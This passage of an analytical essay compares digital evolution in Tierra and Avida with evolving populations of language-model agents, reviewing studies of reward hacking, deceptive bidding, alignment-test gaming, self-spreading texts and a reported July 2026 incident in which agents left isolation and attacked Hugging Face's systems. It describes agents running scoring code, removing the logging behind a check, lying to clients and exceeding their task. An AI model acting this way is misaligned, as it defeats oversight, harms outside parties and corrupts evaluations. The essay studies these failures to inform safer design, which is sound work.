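| Records the program can alter | a program deleted the files of correct answers | an agent removed the logging behind its check |
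| Access to the evaluator | Avida's organisms responded to the test's inputs | a CloudCast program found and ran the scoring code |
| A language model in the test | no such test | questions that announced a system override |

The exploits in the last two rows look new. Finding the evaluator by name or faking a system message takes several elements that are useless separately, and both exploits draw on what people have written about software, so blind mutation would be very unlikely to produce them. But a model that mostly writes sensible code may seldom propose anything as odd as a robot that vibrates across the floor, so it could miss flaws that only strange programs trigger.

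Nobody seems to have measured whether language models find loopholes faster than random mutation does. A simple test would be to run the same selection with random mutation and with a language model, using one evaluator with a known flaw, and count how many programs each tries before the first exploit. Kumar and colleagues note that their system could run on random mutation, but they did not run it that way.

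Suppose again that one random variant in 10,000 triggers a flaw, so that 24,000 variants give a 91% chance of an exploit. If one model-written program in 100 triggers it, about 240 programs give the same chance. If only one in a million does, even 24,000 programs will almost certainly miss the flaw. Whether a model finds exploits more efficiently than random mutation probably depends on the flaw, and on whether one counts programs, time or money.

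Dharna and colleagues argue that modern models can "supercharge" the old failures. They present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, in a sequel to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. Neither collection can show how often exploits occur.

Rates from separate studies would not settle it either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns against pooling them because each depends on the task and the setup. It asks researchers to state how many independent runs they did, whether the model could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. It also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. If that difference holds up, the exploit rate depends on how developers trained the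 model that writes the mutations, a variable that random bit flips don't have.

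## What has been seen in competing populations of language-model agents?

Language models can write programs that compete with one another, but in other recent experiments the competitors are language-model agents, which trade, bid, answer questions or talk to one another. Researchers often call the results evolution, and three questions help to judge that claim. Do agents pass something on to new agents, with successful agents leaving more copies, or does each agent only revise its own behaviour? Did the agents misbehave without encouragement, or did the set-up encourage it? Was the behaviour parasitism, cheating or a loophole exploit?

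Five studies from 2026 give enough detail to answer this question. One is the market in which Pilgrim and colleagues priced the length of answers. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates farms that decide how much of their output to give to humans. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) breeds simulated models by their test scores. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) measures how playing games against other agents changes an agent.

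| Study | Competitors | What new agents inherit | What decides who gets copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | a rewritten system prompt | profit |
| Chassang | 100 farms run by GPT-6 Luna | a short list of written principles | output invested in expansion |
| Eicher | simulated models, with no language model involved | a list of "beliefs", each a pair of numbers | score on a test |
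| Ying and colleagues | pairs of bidders, from six models | nothing | nothing |
| Chang and colleagues | groups of three players, from four models | nothing | nothing |

### Prompts under selection

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version of their market ten times. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where it charged for tokens, accuracy fell to 10% and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. In the control without money, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and answers got longer. With only ten runs, neither change in the control was statistically significant, but both were in the opposite direction to those in the token market. If repeated rewriting had any effect, it made the prompts more elaborate, so accuracy in the token market fell in spite of it.

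Selection was fast. About two of the 20 agents went bankrupt in each round of the token market, so the population turned over roughly two and a half times in 25 rounds. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Selection had probably not finished, because an agent that earns 100 units and spends 160 tokens each round still loses 60 units and goes bankrupt in its 17th round.

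Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the control, so the link comes from the model and not from selection. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Late agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", which shows how the collapse happened.

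This is real inheritance and selection, and nobody prompted the bad answers. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payment rule. But to demonstrate correlated traits, the researchers chose to pay for any answer, right or wrong, and picked a task in which short answers were already likely to be wrong.

The agents interacted only by competing for places, so there were no hosts to exploit and no cooperation to cheat on. A loophole exploit can spread without the exploiter knowing the rule, so the agents' ignorance of the payment rule doesn't rule one out. These prompts resemble the evolved sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list, because both were rewarded for output that nobody had checked.

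### Farms that stop sharing

In Chassang's simulation, 50 farms grow barley and 50 grow hops. In each round, every farm chooses a seed and meets a farm of the other kind. Each reads the other's principles, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms die every round, and each replacement copies the principles of a surviving line, chosen with probability proportional to its investment. Every farm also revises its principles at the end of the round. A run lasts 100 rounds, and Chassang did ten runs for each starting set of principles.

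All farms began with a rule to return at least half of their beer to humans. When that and a warning about rotten seeds were the only rules, humans received 13.9% of the beer over the whole run. Adding a rule to refuse trade with farms that don't share raised this to 21.6%, and a rule to refuse partners who are not selective themselves raised it to 26.7%. By the last 20 rounds, sharing had fallen to about 6% in all three versions. The farms seldom dropped the sharing rule outright, but it became weaker or conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds yield most.

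It is easy to see why selection works against sharing here. A farm that keeps all its beer invests twice as much as one that gives away half, so while such farms are rare, each wins about twice as many of the vacant places. With 40% of farms replaced per round, a selfish line would grow by a factor of

0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

in each round, and a single selfish farm would have about 15 descendants after eight rounds.

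Even without selection, farms would tend to lose the rule about sharing. In each round, every farm has a one-in-four chance that the software replaces one of its ten possible principles with a new one based on the farm's latest results. The sharing rule therefore has a 2.5% chance of being replaced each round, and its chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, although a new principle could also bring sharing back. The versions differ only in their starting principles, so they don't show how much of the decline is due to selection. A control in which chance decides who expands, like the one in the arithmetic market, would separate the effect of selection from that of replacement.

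Selfish farms are not cheaters in the biological sense, because sending beer to humans does not help other farms reproduce. They stopped doing something that reduced their own reproduction and brought them no benefit, much as the organisms of Network Tierra lost their sensory cells while bugs made the sensors useless. Chassang deliberately designed the game so that sending beer to humans conflicts with reproducing. His experiment therefore shows how written principles decay under that conflict, but not how often real deployments create it.

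### When test scores decide who reproduces

Eicher's simulation contains no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how well it makes the model score on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score and does harm. "Deceptive" describes the belief's effect, as with the robots that misled each other with lights.

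The two numbers come from a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, which measures how well the test tracks real value. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share is 25% with a worthless test (ρ = 0), about 17% with ρ = 0.5, about 10% with ρ = 0.8, and zero with a perfect test.

Models then reproduce with a probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is the test score and β sets how strongly the score counts. If one model scores 0.2 more than another, it gets about 1.2 times as many offspring when β is 1 and about 20 times as many when β is 15.

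Without mutation, the deceptive share under a worthless test rose to 35% on average over 50 runs. The strength of selection hardly affected the final share, because selection could only act on the beliefs the first models already held. When mutation supplied new beliefs, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models' real value did not rise with the score and was slightly lower than under weak selection.

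Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, and 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The rise was smaller than it appears, because the 10% covers only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes any belief that scores well and does harm. The neutral cluster lies close to the dividing lines, so some of its beliefs also do both, and the true starting share must have been above 10%.

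He also tried several remedies. Making the test track value better over time cut the deceptive share by about four percentage points but lowered scores. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when used on its own. Only combining both remedies with mutation reduced deception and raised real value without lowering scores; deception fell by about nine points.

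Eicher built inheritance and selection into the simulation, and the behaviour is a loophole exploit, since a deceptive belief spreads by passing a flawed test. But Eicher also supplied the deceptive beliefs, so the simulation doesn't test whether language models would develop them. It shows what follows if they do and if test scores decide which models people build on.

### Agents that revise their own strategy

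Ying and colleagues' paper has "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins" in its title, and its abstract describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, the game-theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once a whole population uses it. Their experiment cannot test this because it has no population. Two agents bid for a contract, then one of them reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions once. Nothing passes to any other agent, so this is learning within one agent.

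Each of the 50 scenarios gives a client's requirements and a private profile of what each bidder can do. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim. A second copy of GPT-4o compares the claims with the profiles and counts the false ones. The bidders ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2.

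In the version whose instructions did not mention lying, 84% to 94% of sessions contained a falsehood before any agent had revised anything, and 90% to 98% did after one revision. The share of turns with a falsehood rose more clearly, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. Most of the dishonesty therefore came from the models and the situation, and revision added to it.

The researchers also designed the profiles to create an incentive to lie, without instructing the bidders to do so. In the example, neither bidder can meet both requirements, the client cannot check anything, and lying has no later consequences. The behaviour is closest to a loophole exploit in which the client plays the role of the test being exploited.

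The paper's other main claim is that deceptive strategies transfer to new tasks better than honest ones. Agents told to prioritise winning over truth used their revised strategies in nine new scenarios, and those running on Gemini and Qwen won every contract. The Qwen agents told to stay honest won 67%. But the researchers ran this test with only three models, and only in the version whose instructions allowed lying. Under those instructions, even the Gemini and Kimi agents told to stay honest made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues read this as greater rhetorical effort, although by their own definition the measure counts false claims.

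Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the contests behind the "before" figures, each bidder makes one pitch and the client must choose one of two bidders, yet neither bidder's win rate exceeds 12%. With one pitch per session, the shares of sessions and turns containing a falsehood should also be equal, but for Qwen they are 88% and 52%. The models probably did lie readily, since two people who checked 50 sessions largely agreed with the automatic auditor, but the size of the improvement after revision is much less certain.

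Chang and colleagues found that an agent can change without rewriting its instructions. Three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, talking before they chose whether to cooperate. The researchers gave them yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after the games. After playing against others with the same neutral instructions, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with statements that the ends justify the means 19 percentage points more often. Llama 3.3 also became more antisocial, while Qwen2.5 became less antisocial and gpt-oss-120b barely changed.

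The results cover more than 3,500 games, so the differences between models are unlikely to be noise. But each game began with fresh agents, so no change could build up over generations. Questionnaire answers also aren't actions. The instructions called every agent "a competitive game player", which may have made some models more competitive.

### Results that point the other way

Competition does not always favour selfish agents. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, put agents with different moral dispositions into a simulated hunter-gatherer society. In 20 runs across four settings, cooperation and mutual help were the main factors in which agents survived, and selfishness was a strong disadvantage. The result plausibly differs from that of the beer farms because hunter-gatherers who help each other get help back, whereas the farms gave their beer to outsiders who could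 do nothing for them.

The choice of model matters as well. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. For ten generations, agents played a game in which they could give to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control run without selection, so biases in how each model rewrites a strategy could explain part of the difference.

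Aggression can also depend on what the agents compete for. In the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive. There were no attacks when every agent survived and they competed for mates instead. The paper attributes all of this behaviour to what the models learned in training. If that is right, a population of agents can show aggression or hoarding in its first round, before any selection, whereas Tierra's ancestor had no parasitic behaviour.

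### Text that agents pass on

Tierra's parasites reproduced by running their host's copying code. The closest analogue among language-model agents is a text that leads an agent to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built such texts in *Mind Viruses* and studied how far they spread. Some carried harmless themes, such as a love of whales, and others carried harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people.

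In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one agent a text and allowed it only to send messages to the others. They counted another agent as infected if its own memory file clearly promoted the text's theme at the end. A text about AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless texts spread more widely. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

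The other experiment passed a text along a chain of up to ten meetings. At each meeting, two agents exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. If the chance of infection at each meeting is *p*, a text can keep spreading as long as each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is more than six if *p* is one in six.

Agents usually retold the text in their own words, so it changed as it spread. One text about American dominance ended up about the computer systems that the agents ran on. Some texts lost almost all of their original message and still spread as well as before. This is a small case of implicit fitness, because versions that fail to persuade the next agent leave no descendants. Nothing in this chain rewards keeping the theme, much as Tierra didn't reward the parasite for keeping the copying code it could borrow. But a model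 may also tend to soften whatever it retells, and the experiment doesn't separate that tendency from selection.

Tierra's parasite had its own processor and lacked only the copying code. A text that spreads between language-model agents has neither, so the host does all the work of reading, rewriting and sending it, often instead of its assigned task. The text is therefore more like a biological virus, and it burdens its host more than Tierra's first parasite did.

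All of these texts trace back to human design. The researchers chose the themes and built the goal of spreading into the process, a language model rewrote the candidates, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. No person wrote the wording of the versions late in a chain, so they come closest to unauthored texts, but they still descend from a designed ancestor, as everything in Tierra did. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that such texts could also arise without design, and call the present risk real but limited.

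### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the research organisation METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

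The agents did not reproduce. Chassang notes that the published reports show no sign of agents making full copies of themselves. The test started new agents whether or not earlier ones had done well. He nevertheless sees strong evidence of evolution among memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that spread by being copied from mind to mind.

The reports do show ideas and behaviour spreading from one agent to another. An early agent misunderstood how its task was scored. About ten hours after the message board started, a new agent with the same task found the board, received the earlier agent's notes and accepted everything in them, including the mistake. It then began to organise hundreds of others. Another agent reasoned that an attack on outside systems was beyond its task, but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least one looked at the board,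 judged the activity unethical and decided not to join.

For the ideas to evolve, they would have to vary as well as be passed on, and the better ones would have to spread further because of what they did for the agents that held them. The accounts that Chassang quotes do not show this. The same pattern could arise if every newcomer read the same few early messages.

The episode comes closest to a loophole exploit, because the agents were trying to work out the scoring instead of doing the task as set. The test called for hacking, but not for attacks on an outside company. The episode was not parasitism, because an agent that posted a discovery lost nothing when others used it. It was also not cheating on cooperation, because the agents cooperated with each other and the harm fell on outsiders.

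The incident does illustrate one way agents differ from earlier digital organisms. When one of Sims's swimmers hit on an error in the simulated physics, only its descendants could benefit. On the message board, one agent's discovery was available to unrelated agents within hours. Bacteria similarly pass rings of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, to unrelated cells. When agents share discoveries this way, all of them can use a flaw that only one in a thousand would find, without any reproduction or selection.

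## Which design lessons carry over to populations of language-model agents?

Language-model agents share only some of the conditions that shaped what happened in Tierra and Avida. The most obvious difference is how variation arises. Bit flips in Tierra were unrelated to what the organism needed, whereas an agent can revise its instructions in light of its past performance. In Chassang's farm simulation, the prompt for revising a farm's principles includes an instruction to add new observations, especially about which seeds yield most. Useful changes therefore arrive sooner than they would by chance. But revision also favors some changes over others, so notes about seeds can crowd out a principle about sharing beer even without selection.

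Agents also start with a lot of knowledge and with norms from their training, whereas Tierra's ancestor contained only 80 instructions for copying itself. The agents that bid for contracts in 2026 made false claims before they had revised anything, while some language models hardly ever passed on the harmful texts that spread among other models. Much of a population's behavior may therefore be present in its first generation, and selection then changes how common it is. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it exactly. He adds that models have read about business ethics and charitable giving, so concern for humans may sometimes return after a lineage has lost it.

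Generations of agents are few and expensive. Ray's laptop executed 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, enough for nearly 15,000 copies of the ancestor. In one run of Chassang's simulation, 100 farms each make up to four decisions in each of 100 rounds, so producing 4,000 replacement farms takes about 40,000 calls to a language model. He set the rates of death and mutation high to save money.

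People can read what agents inherit if it is text. A prompt such as "You are a silent calculator" needs little analysis, whereas Ray had to trace machine code to learn how a parasite worked. This advantage disappears if agents evolve through further training. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security problems, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that developers can reverse a change to an agent's text but cannot precisely roll back a change to its weights.

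Finally, an agent may recognise that it is in a test. Avida's organisms that "played dead" were only responding to particular numbers, a response that took many generations to evolve. A language model's training text includes material about tests and simulations, and the model that wrote questions for the three-doors puzzle described its plan as an attack on the simulation. An agent could guess that it is being tested and act on that guess in its first test. It is unclear how much this matters in evolving populations, because Pilgrim and Chassang designed their experiments to study other things.

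### The arguments about transfer

Lehman and colleagues regard evolution as an algorithmic process that does not depend on its medium, and digital evolution as a real instance of it rather than a simulation. They even suggest that evolutionary surprises may be universal in complex evolving systems. On this view, the design lessons should carry over even when the things being copied are prompts.

Ray's evidence for a general tendency toward exploitation was how easily it appeared. In *Emergence* (1995), he stresses that nobody programmed the interactions between Tierra's organisms, and that they arose from the first organism he designed, in his first instruction set. Because they appeared on the first attempt, they were probably not a rare accident.

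Chassang argues for transfer by modelling his farms with equations from evolutionary game theory, a field that developed around animal behaviour. He uses the equations to choose which principles are worth an expensive simulation. The equations implied that plain generosity would not last and that farms which refuse selfish partners would do better. The simulations partly matched these predictions, as sharing lasted longer among the farms that refused selfish partners but still collapsed.

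These lessons may not carry over to language-model agents. Ray (1995) warns in *Respecting the Medium* that preconceptions from natural life may be wrong for an artificial medium, and calls getting the transfer right an art. He was writing about moving from biology to computers, but moving from machine code to language-model agents raises the same problem. The precedents are also narrow. They come from blind replicators in small worlds, and Lehman and colleagues picked the best-known stories about loopholes from a larger set. Chassang calls his farming game a "mouse model" and admits that whole agents reproduce in it, which did not happen in the Hugging Face attack.

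I think the two sides are mostly talking about different things.

Selection works the same way in both settings. If copies with some trait leave more copies, the trait spreads, whether it is in machine code or in a prompt, and Pilgrim's market for answers demonstrated this with prompts. The particular traits that appeared in digital evolution carry over less easily. Tierra went from parasites to hyperparasites to cheaters under one set of rules, and Ray's records don't show how often it did so. For loopholes, the randomness of mutation weakens the comparison less than it seems to. If random changes could find flaws in a test, informed changes will probably find flaws too, though not always the same ones.

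### Who may read, run and copy what

Tierra's organisms could read and run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it, which Ray compared to a semi-permeable membrane. He restricted writing because programs in Core War and similar worlds, which have no such protection, destroy one another on contact. Parasites were possible in Tierra because organisms could still read and run each other's code. Avida blocked both and never had Tierra's kind of parasite.

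Completely separating agents should prevent parasitism, as it did in Avida, because an agent cannot exploit files and messages it cannot reach. But separation also prevents cooperation. Ray's two half-programs could reproduce only because each could run the other's code, and agents that share nothing cannot divide up work.

Ray's halfway arrangement is less safe for agents, because it relies on reading being harmless. A Tierran organism that reads a neighbour's instruction only copies a number, but a text can change what an agent does next, and the agent may save part of it in its own memory. Write protection does not prevent this, because the agent itself writes to its memory. In the experiments with self-spreading texts, the agent that first carried the text could only send messages, and that was enough for the text to spread. The lesson about permissions therefore carries over partly,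 since isolation protects agents, but read-only access protects them much less than it protected Tierra's organisms.

### Who pays for the computation

Parasites in Tierra ran their hosts' code on their own processor time, while parasites in Avida used their hosts' processor time and did far more damage.

When one agent uses another's tool, the designer of the population has to decide whose budget covers it. If it is the owner's, a popular tool can use up the owner's budget. If it is the user's, the owner loses nothing directly, but the tool could spend more of the user's budget than the job needs. Tierra's hyperparasites multiplied in much the same way, by using the processors of parasites that ran their code.

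The lesson carries over where agents have separate budgets and the successful ones get copied, but not where one company pays a single bill for all its agents, because then no agent runs short. Charging agents for what they use protects them from one another, but it also favors whatever behavior is charged least. In Pilgrim's experiment, charging agents for every token made their answers much less accurate.

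### Ray's simulated computer

Ray's most urgent reason for running Tierra on a simulated computer was containment. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. He remarked that the viruses and worms of the time could copy themselves but "fortunately" could not evolve. On a simulated computer, his organisms were only data, no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

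Ray's two other reasons were that a system written for one real machine would become obsolete along with it, and that real machine languages are so brittle that evolution might not get far in them. He noted that if evolution could not get far in them, the other two reasons could be moot.

Neither the containment nor the brittleness protects anyone from language-model agents. Ray used a text file as an example of something harmless, but an agent's genome is often a text file, and any other agent that reads it may act on it. Language models also tolerate changes of wording that would break a machine-code program, so the text they read is already suited to evolution, though nobody designed it to be. The self-spreading texts changed at nearly every retelling and some still spread. Ray's viruses and worms could not have spread with changes that frequent.

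Ray's reason for containing his organisms applies even more strongly to language-model agents, but his method does not carry over. His organisms' code ran only inside Tierra, so copying Tierra's whole memory onto another computer would have done nothing unless that computer was also running Tierra. Operators can put agents on a closed network, or give them imitation shops and servers to work with, but these measures limit only the agents' connections. A closed network fails as soon as an agent finds a way out, as agents did in July 2026 when they reached Hugging Face's systems.

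### Tests that resemble real work

Ofria drew his test's numbers from the same source as the main population's so that organisms could no longer use them to distinguish the test. The same principle applies to language-model agents. If a test consistently differs from ordinary work, it rewards any agent that behaves differently when that difference is present.

Matching test conditions to real ones is much harder with agents. An Avida organism took in only a few numbers, so Ofria knew exactly what it could respond to. An agent might respond to an implausible company name, a tidy set of files, or an odd lack of other people. Containment makes this worse, because an imitation shop is safer than a real one but easier to recognise. The lesson carries over, but designers will seldom be able to follow it completely. Recorded tasks from real work would at least remove the cues that come from invented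 tasks.

### Repeated measurement along lineages

Ofria's organisms still evaded his test after he matched its inputs to those in the main population. He succeeded only when he stopped relying on a single test and tracked replication speed along each lineage in the main population.

The arithmetic favours repeated checks of agents as well. Suppose an agent cuts corners on one task in 20, at random. A single check misses this 95% of the time. The chance that 100 randomly chosen checks all miss it is

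0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 170. If the agent cuts corners only when it does not recognise a check, however, extra checks of the recognisable kind add nothing. The checks then have to cover its real work, after it has finished, which is closer to what Ofria did.

His solution is harder to apply to agents for two reasons. He was measuring copying speed, which is a single number, while people usually want several things from an agent and can't measure some of them well. An Avida organism also inherits everything from one parent, whereas agents pick up notes and tools from unrelated agents. A record of which agent descends from which would not have shown how ideas spread on the Hugging Face message board. This lesson carries over partly, but operators would have to track texts and tools too.

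### Reading the winners

An exploit that works puts the agent or program using it among the winners, so people can find exploits faster by inspecting the winners than by inspecting a random sample. This is how researchers found the CloudCast programs that ran their own scoring code.

Agents are easier to inspect than digital organisms, and reading their prompts takes a manageable amount of time. Pilgrim's experiment produced 1,751 agents. At five minutes per prompt, a person would need about 146 hours to read them all, but under two hours to read the 20 that remain at the end of one run.

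Ray told Messenger that he could rerun an experiment exactly and recover anything he had missed. Nobody can do that with agents that use live web pages or a model that its supplier has since changed, so operators have to save anything they may want to read later. A prompt may also fail to describe what the agent does. And if a reader's approval decides which agents survive, prompts that merely read well gain an advantage. Despite these limits, the lesson carries over, and it works better for agents than for organisms as long as the agents inherit text and not weights.

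### Expecting every fix to meet a new exploit

Ofria needed three attempts, and Krcah's second score for jumping creatures only led to a different trick. After each fix, selection favored whatever succeeded under the new rule.

One response is to let the tests evolve as well. *Creativity in Evolution* describes a study in which test cases evolved to be harder for a population of algorithms while the algorithms evolved to handle them. These algorithms were consistently better and faster than those that evolved against a fixed set of tests. This approach would suit agents, although someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and harder tests don't fix a flaw in that decision.

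Lin and colleagues point out that when agents can rewrite their own structure, they can also change any guardrail or permission check inside it. Avida had no close equivalent, because its organisms could not reach the experimenter's checks. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had already done this by removing the logging that a check depended on. The lesson therefore applies more strongly to language-model agents, and it implies that designers should keep each fix outside anything the agents can edit.

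### Agents that define their own success

Ray argued that Tierra's organisms set their own standards of success because they did their own copying. He quoted Peter Cariani's remark that devices with their own standards "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because those standards might well come to differ from ours.

The remark posed no problem for Ray's project, since he had no task for his organisms and wanted only diversity. It matters to anyone who wants a population of agents to be both inventive and useful, because the freedom that lets organisms succeed in ways no designer thought of also lets them stop doing what the designer wanted.

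A designer can take a middle course by letting agents coevolve in a fixed game. This gives up some novelty, but the designer knows what success will mean. According to *Creativity in Evolution*, coevolving organisms generally still compete in a game that the experimenter has specified, and have no way to develop entirely new games. The Core War champions, for example, became better fighters but could not have become anything else.

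Unlike Tierra's ancestor, agents start with norms, which might slow the drift. Chassang's farms started with an explicit rule to share with humans but ended up sharing very little. His equations may explain why the farms could not enforce the rule on one another.

If farms refuse to trade with partners that do not share, a farm that drops this policy loses nothing, because no other farm checks for the policy, and it gains the trades it used to refuse. As enforcement fades, farms that keep all their beer do best. Adding a rule to refuse partners that do not enforce sharing has the same weakness, because farms can drop that rule without losing anything. Chassang's solution is a rule that refers to itself, under which a farm refuses any partner without a rule like its own. In a very large population, this keeps out rare selfish farms, because they can trade only with each other.

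In a small population, chance can make selfish farms common enough to win. If *u* is the selfish share of the population and the enforcers give away a fraction *s* of their beer, the average amounts left for expansion are

selfish farm: *u*
enforcer: (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)

When *s* is one half, selection favours selfish farms once their share of the population, *u*, passes 1/3. Enforcers that start out rare would need to pass two thirds. In a population of *N* farms, a single enforcer is (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) times as likely to take over a selfish population as a single selfish farm is to take over an enforcing one. With ten farms and *s* at one half, that ratio is 1/512.

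Enforcement also made trades less likely to succeed. In the simulation, 99% of attempted trades succeeded among the simply generous farms, compared with 76% among farms that started with the self-referring rule. Farms that started with the self-referring rule gave humans a larger share of a smaller total, and humans did not receive significantly more beer than under the simpler rule of refusing partners that don't share.

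Chassang then proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share their beer with humans and refuse some trades only while enough of the population is like them. When they are too few, they trade with anyone and keep all their beer. With suitable thresholds, this type persists in his equations, and in the simulation it kept sharing higher, and for longer, than the other sets of principles did. But humans receive nothing whenever the pragmatic farms are scarce. The scheme also requires farms to be able to read each other's principles before trading. Chassang treats this as something designers can arrange, which is reasonable for text, but a farm may not follow its written principles.

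Cariani's remark also applies to language-model agents. Good norms at the start and enforcement between agents seem to slow the drift, but neither stopped it in the farm game. That game is designed to make sharing conflict with reproduction, so its results don't show how fast agents would drift where the two conflict less.

### An imagined experiment with shared skills

Some of these lessons make predictions that an experiment could test. The following one is imaginary, and its numbers are only for illustration.

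Twenty agents run on the same model and earn money by completing tasks. They share a library of skills, which are files of code or instructions for particular jobs. Any agent may run any skill and pays for its own runs, but only a skill's author may change it. Each round, the library saves each agent that uses it 30 units of computing, and each author uses 20 units to keep its skills up to date, because the tasks keep changing. After each round, the software removes the two least profitable agents and replaces them with slightly rewritten copies of profitable ones. All the original agents write skills.

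The predicted parasite is an agent that runs other agents' skills but maintains none. If one author maintains the library, that author gains 10 units per round and each of the other agents gains 30. An author always gains 20 units less per round than its neighbours, however valuable its work is to them, so selection should remove authors.

The result would probably not look like the host-parasite cycles in Tierra, where parasites died when no host was in range, which let the hosts recover. In the library, one copy of a skill serves every agent and keeps working after its author has gone. Lin and colleagues describe useful tools persisting in an agent's library through later generations. Here nobody could update a dead author's skills, so they would slowly become useless, and by then few lineages would still be writing new ones. Some agents might write them anyway, because the model tends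 to be helpful or because an agent notices that a skill has stopped working. Less skill-writing should therefore survive than in a control where agents are removed and copied at random.

If the only change is that every user pays the author a 2-unit fee per run, and each agent uses the library once a round, the author gains 30 − 20 + 19 × 2 = 48 units and the others gain 28 each. Any fee above 1 unit puts the author ahead, so living off other agents' skills is no longer the better strategy.

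Income now depends on how often others run a skill, so the next exploit is likely to be a skill that attracts runs without doing more work. An author might split one job into five skills, or give a skill a description that matches almost any search. Like Tierra's hyperparasites, this exploit would take resources, in this case from users, whereas the first parasite took information from authors. If no such skills appeared over many rounds with the fee, that would be evidence against the idea that each fix is followed by a new exploit.

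### What would count as unprompted

For either exploit to count as unprompted, neither the agents' instructions nor those of the model that rewrites them should suggest it, and the rewriting model should not know how payment works. The behaviour should be rare in the first round, since otherwise the model had the habit before any selection. It should then become more common than in the control, and offspring should inherit it. Agents that don't write skills should also do worse than authors when each kind has its own library, and better when the two share one. Biologists use this test for cheaters, and here it would distinguish agents that depend on others from agents that don't need skills.

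Surprise is a poor criterion for calling an exploit unprompted. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed three criteria for calling a result emergent, which they named design, observation and surprise. An exploit that somebody predicted would presumably fail on surprise, even if nobody had prompted it. Lehman and colleagues also point out that surprise is subjective, and that people overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. It would be better to write down predictions beforehand and to use what the experimenters supplied to judge whether an exploit was unprompted.

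Even then, the word would mean less than it did in Tierra. Ray's ancestor program contained nothing about parasites, whereas a language model's training data covers free riders, misleading advertisements and quite possibly Tierra itself. An experiment can show that nobody asked the agents to exploit each other, but it can't show that they came up with the idea without help.
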